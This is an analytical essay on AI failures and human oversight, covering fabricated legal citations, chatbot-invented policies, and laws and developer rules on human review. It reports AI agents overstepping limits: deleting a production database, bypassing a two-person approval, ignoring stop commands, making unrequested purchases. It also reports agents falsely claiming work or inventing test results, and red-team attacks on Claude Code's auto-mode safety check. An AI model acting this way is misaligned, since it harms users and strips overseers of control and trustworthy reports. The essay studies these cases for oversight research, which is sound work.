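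The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that Air Canada apparently offered no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used or who had built it, so it may not have been a language model. The lack of evidence also limits the precedent, since the tribunal asked whether the airline had been careful, and a firm that could show thorough testing might escape liability for a rare error. The award gave Air Canada little financial reason to change anything, because few customers will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

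A similar mistake can cost a company more in lost customers than in damages. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an AI support agent at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, that answered customers under the name "Sam". It blamed a login fault on a company policy that did not exist. Customers took this as an official statement and complained in public, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions.

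### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers can't claim the protection that Moffatt received, because checking their sources is part of their job. The first prominent American court filing with cases invented by a chatbot came to light in 2023. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping the story would spread widely enough to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake.

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. Willison counted 116 cases in May 2025. By late December the database held 712, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026), which cites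 Charlotin's page. The database grew by about three cases a day between the first two counts and five a day between the last two. Some of that growth may be due to judges and opposing lawyers learning what to look for.

Some courts have imposed severe penalties. In *ByoPlanet*, a Florida case, a lawyer kept filing invented citations after the court warned him about them. The judge dismissed the cases, referred him to the state bar and ordered him to pay $85,567 towards the other side's fees. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama judge publicly reprimanded the lawyers responsible, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the bar. They argued that real cases supported the same point, but the judge called that luck and gave them no credit for it. She also refused to count embarrassing press coverage as part of the punishment.

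Clients can suffer too. In an Illinois appeal over the termination of parental rights, a lawyer cited eight cases that did not exist. The court made him give up the $6,925.62 he had received for the appeal and pay another $1,000, but his client had still gone through the appeal with a brief that cited false authorities.

Judges have made the same mistake. A federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion after the defendant, who had a reason to read it closely, pointed out errors the judge had missed. The judge later blamed an intern who had used ChatGPT. A judge in Mississippi withdrew an order and blamed his law clerk.

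Checking that a cited case exists would catch only some of these errors. Charlotin's database includes a run of 42 decisions dated 14 to 30 July 2025. In more than half of them, his coding records false quotations or misdescribed material, often alongside invented cases. Five involved no invented authority, so confirming that every cited case was real would have revealed nothing wrong in them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify both that the authorities exist and that they "are accurately cited"; verifying the accuracy of a citation properly requires reading the case.

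### Why the penalties have not stopped it

Riana Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. One possible reason is that most of the people involved in the same 42 decisions had no professional licence to lose.

| Who relied on the false material | Decisions | Financial penalty recorded |
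|---|---|---|
| People or firms without a lawyer | 23 | 3 |
| Lawyers | 17 | 9 |
| Judges | 2 | 0 |

People who represented themselves often received only a warning. That may stop them from repeating the mistake, but the next person to ask a chatbot for help with a lawsuit has probably never heard of the warning.

Lawyers have more to lose, but the typical penalty is far below the $85,567 in *ByoPlanet*. The median was $2,500 among the seven lawyers in this group with penalties in American dollars. Suppose one brief in fifty contains an invented case and the court always notices and imposes that amount. Checking would then save an average of $50 per brief, which is less than most lawyers charge for an hour. The added risk of a bar referral or a lost client makes checking worthwhile, but only for a lawyer who thinks about that risk before filing.

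Some lawyers say they didn't know that language models could invent cases. One said this about ChatGPT in a Chicago bankruptcy case. The judge wrote that any lawyer still unaware of the danger "is living in a cloud" and fined him $5,500.

The person who signs a filing is also often not the one who used the AI. Lawyers have blamed a paralegal and a law clerk, and the two judges blamed an intern and a clerk. In each case, the signer was supposed to review the document. A supervising lawyer who assumes that her clerk has checked the citations will approve them, and knowing that another lawyer was fined for doing this doesn't help her find out that her own clerk used a chatbot.

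Specialist legal research tools that look up documents before answering still made things up 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited by UNC Law Library. A lawyer who buys such a tool because of the sanctions may feel safer and check less.

The rising count doesn't prove that penalties have no effect, because nobody knows how many filings people now write with AI. If three times as many people used it and each was half as likely to file an invented case, the total would still rise by half.

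### Invented references in a consultant's report

In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a A$440,000 report to a government department. Wang and colleagues report that it contained academic references and a quotation from a Federal Court judgment that a set of tools built on GPT-4o had fabricated. Deloitte's staff could have caught the errors before delivery, and the department could have caught them before publication, but an academic outside both organisations found them afterwards. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

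The department was in a weaker position than a court to catch false citations, because opposing lawyers in a lawsuit have a direct interest in finding them. A client who has paid for expert work usually wants to use it, and may take a long reference list as evidence that someone has done the reading. The department got a partial refund only because an outsider with the right knowledge happened to look at the work.

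### A database deleted in nine seconds

A coding agent's mistake on Friday 24 April 2026 left no time for anyone to catch it, unlike an invented reference, which stays on the page until someone finds it. PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, was using Cursor's agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in its test environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent hit a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. About nine seconds later the live database was gone, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

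PocketOS's customers were the first to suffer. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of who the drivers were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Nobody at PocketOS had a chance to refuse the command. Crane had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor advertised protection against destructive actions, but neither prevented the deletion. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. A developer would have had to look up that string to learn that the volume held live data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

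Crane calls this statement a confession and treats it as evidence of why the agent acted. It deserves less weight, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to his question, and an explanation can fit the facts without describing what led to the deletion. The list of rules the agent had broken is more useful, since Crane could check it against the rules he had set.

Crane blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway. He had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed. He conceded that the sign-up steps hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave a token more access than the work needed.

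Railway recovered the data within days from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. Railway extended the delay to those commands and to backups, and said it would reconsider how it presents its token types. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

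The 48-hour delay works even if nobody reads a prompt, because the owner has two days to notice that something is missing, and most people notice the loss of a whole database. A delay helps less when nobody notices the deletion in time, and it doesn't help when an agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

### When the agent gets past the person in charge

Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, a stronger safeguard than a prompt. Wang and colleagues describe how, in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro received an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug. That access let Kiro bypass the second approval, because the rule was designed on the assumption that only the engineer would use it. Kiro deleted and rebuilt an environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards.

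A person who notices an agent making a mistake may still be unable to stop it. A director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what their users intend, watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox. It kept going despite the stop commands she sent from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and shut the program down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

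Purchases also raise the question of who should pay when an agent buys something without being asked. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. A bank could call the payment authorised because he had let the agent use his card, or unauthorised because he had asked it only to find eggs. The reasoning in *Moffatt* doesn't settle the question, because Air Canada's own chatbot had misled the customer, whereas the shop that sold the eggs had filled an ordinary order. It is still unsettled whether the user, the developer or the card issuer should bear the loss.

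### What collections of cases can show

Single cases can't show which failures are typical, so researchers have begun to collect them in large numbers. These collections are biased because they contain mostly errors that got past the person responsible and that someone noticed later. Nobody files an incident report when a doctor spots and corrects a wrong dose, or when an error is never found. Because the caught errors are missing, researchers can't use these collections to calculate what share of errors people catch, however many cases they collect.

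*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused files or could have done so. Problems with human review were a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action; six involved both. One user switched off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

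The 80 reports don't show that switching prompts off is especially dangerous. They make up 28% of the total, but about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start with prompts off. If that share held for all the tools in the collection, automatic approval would appear in about a quarter of the reports even if it made no difference to safety. The comparison is rough, because the reports cover many products and some may not mention the setting. Researchers need to know how often people work without prompts before they can say how risky it is.

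Where the collected reports made it clear, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately, and in 40% of cases some or all of the loss was permanent. In 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. A user who relies on the agent's summary would often miss the damage. The 83% figure is probably too high for agents in general, because people rarely report harm they haven't noticed.

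Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, compared public complaints about AI agents with users' experiences. From samples of Reddit posts, they listed 23 kinds of failure, in which an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They then used a language model to search 163,487 posts and found 4,367 that described at least one of these failures. They also showed descriptions of the failures to 73 frequent users of agents and asked which ones they had experienced. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many users had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03). For example, excessive flattery or apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit cases, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had encountered it.

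Participants' memories were no better a guide to failures. Before seeing any descriptions, they had tried to recall a failure they had experienced, but only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and none mentioned flattery. A company that asks its staff to report problems with an agent will probably hear mostly about the memorable ones.

The failures that participants rated most serious also tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across 23 kinds of failure). These included an agent bypassing security controls, taking a drastic step without asking, and claiming to have done work it hadn't done. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and they judged how noticeable a failure would be rather than trying to spot one. People who had already experienced a failure rated it less serious and were more willing to go on delegating. They may have learned to deal with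 it, or the people hurt most may have stopped using agents and so never joined the study.

For a long-term remedy, participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of suggestions. The file-damage reports give reason to doubt whether this would work. In 56 of those 290 cases, the model had failed to follow an instruction the user had already given, sometimes because a long session had pushed the instruction out of the text the model could still see. Limits on what the agent can access don't depend on the model's memory, but participants who had experienced a failure proposed such limits less often than those who had only imagined one.

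Wang and colleagues drew 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them by how the interaction between person and system broke down. All 12 of their failure types occurred both in systems that involved the user at each step and in systems that worked largely on their own, but some were much more common in one group. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved the more independent systems. In another 152, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. Of those, 114 came from systems that involved the user at each step, so the user's involvement didn't guarantee that anyone would notice the error in time.

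The researchers warn that these counts describe what the press and the public reported. The independent systems are also mostly newer, so some of the contrast may reflect changes in the technology or in what journalists cover. Neither database records whether an approval step existed, how many actions the agent took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Organisations could add those details to their own incident records, along with the errors their reviewers caught in time.

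## Rules on human review: laws and developers' instructions to models

The law now requires a person to take part in some decisions about credit, medical care and jobs, so organisations cannot always choose whether to have an approval step. Developers also give their models written instructions on when to stop and ask. In both cases, the main issue is how much of the decision the person really makes.

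### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Exceptions apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

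The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign every refusal. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token signature doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, one company produced the score and another made the decision. According to the *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions. If that were right,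 SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't have the information.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the law firm Bristows, explains that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's ranking of job applicants could count as the decision if an employer interviews only the top five.

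This test measures the score's influence, so a claimant doesn't have to prove that a loan officer was careless. But it can't distinguish careful review from careless review, because an officer who studies each file and agrees with an accurate score produces the same record as one who reads nothing. Greater independence also doesn't guarantee better decisions. The bankers at the German savings bank often departed from the AI's rating, but their recommendations were no more accurate.

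Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed to stop framing it as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal. The wider package was still before the Council and the Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

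### The AI Act's overseer

The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring and some built into products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of "automation bias", interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

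These duties have no enforcement record yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The National Law Review reported that month that they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

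Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias is weak, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a provider could supply clear controls and a warning for a system whose errors reviewers mostly miss. A stop button is little help against an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. A regulator could make the word "effectively" testable by asking providers what share of planted errors typical overseers catch, but the article doesn't require them to measure this.

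### Insurance denials and dismissals in California

California has narrower rules for particular decisions. Under the statute in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or modify care for reasons of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*.

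The statute specifies more than Article 14 does about the information a reviewer works from. It also requires a written denial to the patient's doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Health plans must decide most advance requests within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, but the statute sets no minimum time for the review. A physician with a long queue could meet the paperwork requirements while approving nearly everything the software suggests.

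Those rules apply to insurers. The proposal relevant to the doctor prescribing a blood thinner is AB 1979, which would require clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can exercise independent judgement when software informs their care. It was still a bill in August, when the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) described it.

California's newest law, SB 947, covers firing and discipline. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version as too broad in October 2025, but he approved SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer that relies on one "primarily", a term the law doesn't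 define, must have a person corroborate the output. If the person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must give any worker it fires or disciplines in this way a written notice with a human contact, and the worker can ask for a description of the data about them.

The reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a delivery company's system recommends firing a driver because a faulty tracker recorded long stops. A manager who checks the tracker's log will find the long stops and confirm the recommendation. Kong and colleagues modelled this double-counting of shared evidence. The law also lists independent sources, such as witness interviews and the employee's work, but lets the employer choose which sources to use. The word "corroborate" may also encourage the manager to look for support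 instead of errors.

The law's strongest feature may be its burden of proof. Once an employer is proven to have used an automated system for the decision, it must show that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. That gives employers a reason to record what the reviewer examined. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can sue for more, including punitive damages.

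### The case against mandatory review

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasize officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all assume officials can tell when to overrule an algorithm, an ability people have not shown. Officials accept bad recommendations and override good ones, and neither explanations nor instructions reliably correct this.

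Policies that require human review can then do harm even if each reviewer tries hard. If an agency cannot justify letting a flawed algorithm decide alone, it can add a reviewer and adopt the algorithm anyway, and officials stop asking whether the algorithm is fit for the job. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, who had the power to overrule it. Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain approval through public, democratic review before adopting it.

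The experiments on advice support much of this, but the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong, since the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did notice faulty scores. Green's remedy doesn't depend on that claim, because an agency could pass the test by showing that its reviewers catch errors. Democratic review would be harder to apply to a private employer or insurer.

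Mitchell and colleagues add that review can get worse with use, because relying on agents erodes the skills people need to check them, much as Bainbridge warned about automated plants. They also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of quality, a tired user who accepts a confident summary helps train the system to produce more confident summaries. The loop is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for declining skill is indirect. For example, one study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about how well people review an agent's actions.

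Their remedies fall into six groups, some for developers and some for the organisations that deploy agents:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction | The overseer records her own decision first, or says what evidence would change her mind |
| Decision design | The agent has limits on what it may do unapproved, and presents related actions as one batch |
| Monitoring | The organisation tracks review times and disagreement, and plants known errors |
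| Training | Overseers regularly do the task without AI, and learn to recognise their own fatigue |
| Scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | The overseer has the right expertise, gains nothing from approving and has no output target |

The paper lists these measures but does not test them together. Answering first helped people examining photographs of meals but not doctors listening to heart sounds. Planted errors are the most useful starting point because they show what share of errors reviewers catch, and an organisation can respond to misses by giving reviewers a rest or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. Separating roles is practical in a hospital but impossible for someone supervising her own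 shopping agent, because she is also the person who wants the purchase.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Experienced Claude Code users do seem to have adapted by interrupting more often, but Anthropic's records don't show whether they catch more errors.

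### Appeals and properly equipped reviewers

A reviewer can be useful to the affected person even if she adds little to the system's average accuracy. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 200 denials, of which 30 are wrong. A physician who reviews them all improves accuracy only if she reverses wrong denials at more than 5.7 times the rate at which she reverses correct ones. If she reviews only appeals, and 20 wrongly denied patients and 30 correctly denied patients appeal, the software is right in 60% of the cases she sees. She then improves accuracy if the ratio is above 1.5. The patients may also supply facts that the software never had.

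In this example, appeals leave ten wrong denials in place, and people who are ill or have little money may be the least able to complain. Appeals work better if the notice gives reasons and a contact, so those requirements in the Californian laws matter as much as the signature. The person who answers the telephone must also have the power to change the outcome.

Green's critics can also point to the conditions under which reviewers do well. The Allegheny workers could compare a score with what they knew about the family and had the authority to override it. Few participants in the experiments on AI advice had comparable information.

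In a European Commission experiment, human resources and banking professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. This is the closest test of the oversight that European law envisages. More time on each case might not have helped much, because this kind of bias shows up only when someone examines the totals by sex or ethnicity. The experiment didn't compare decisions before and after a legal duty took effect, so it tests the assumption behind such laws rather than their effects.

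### Developers' instructions to models

Developers have written rules for when a model should involve a person. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It also tells them to control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within bounds. A "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users when they conflict. On dependence, OpenAI commits in *Our approach to the Model Spec* to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

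Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It directs Claude to avoid drastic or irreversible actions, as well as high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Because waiting for a reply can delay a long task, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices reversible, but the best time to stop is usually just before a destructive action. Claude should also express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and avoid fostering reliance that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy to depend on Claude for it, unless they want to learn programming.

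Product settings turn some of this into fixed behaviour, sometimes in conflicting ways. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. This saves time but removes a chance to find out what the user meant. Yet Anthropic's automated check was weakest when instructions were ambiguous, and most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted an agent to stop in that situation.

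A single answer can also change how much the user will review later. In manual mode, the prompt for a shell command may let the user approve the command and switch to auto mode, which relies less on individual approvals, in one step. The prompt for a plan offers a similar choice. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Sessions in organisations that use Claude Code's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode by default.

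A developer's written instructions don't show whether a model follows them. Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that auto mode stopped inside the company. Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. After an upload failed, it tried to publish an internal report on a public site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs. Anthropic gives no dates, so some of these actions may predate the current constitution, and three selected examples can't establish a failure rate. However, an agent running on a Claude model deleted PocketOS's database three months after the constitution was published.

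To measure compliance, a developer would have to give a model many tasks where a rule applies, including some where the model has a reason to break it, and count how often the model breaks it. Testing a rule against irreversible actions requires tasks where deletion is the easiest solution, and testing a rule about uncertainty requires questions with known answers. Records of how often Claude stops to ask can't replace such tests, because they don't include the times it should have asked and didn't.

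Claude Code's deny rules, by contrast, make the software block listed actions in every mode, whatever the model decides. Anthropic also designed auto mode's check never to approve sending secrets outside the user's environment, even if the user asks. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Both safeguards can fail if they don't cover an action, and the check can also fail to recognise one it covers. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic harmful actions, Anthropic's changes reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than Claude's ordinary mistakes, so 7% is not the check's error rate in everyday use.
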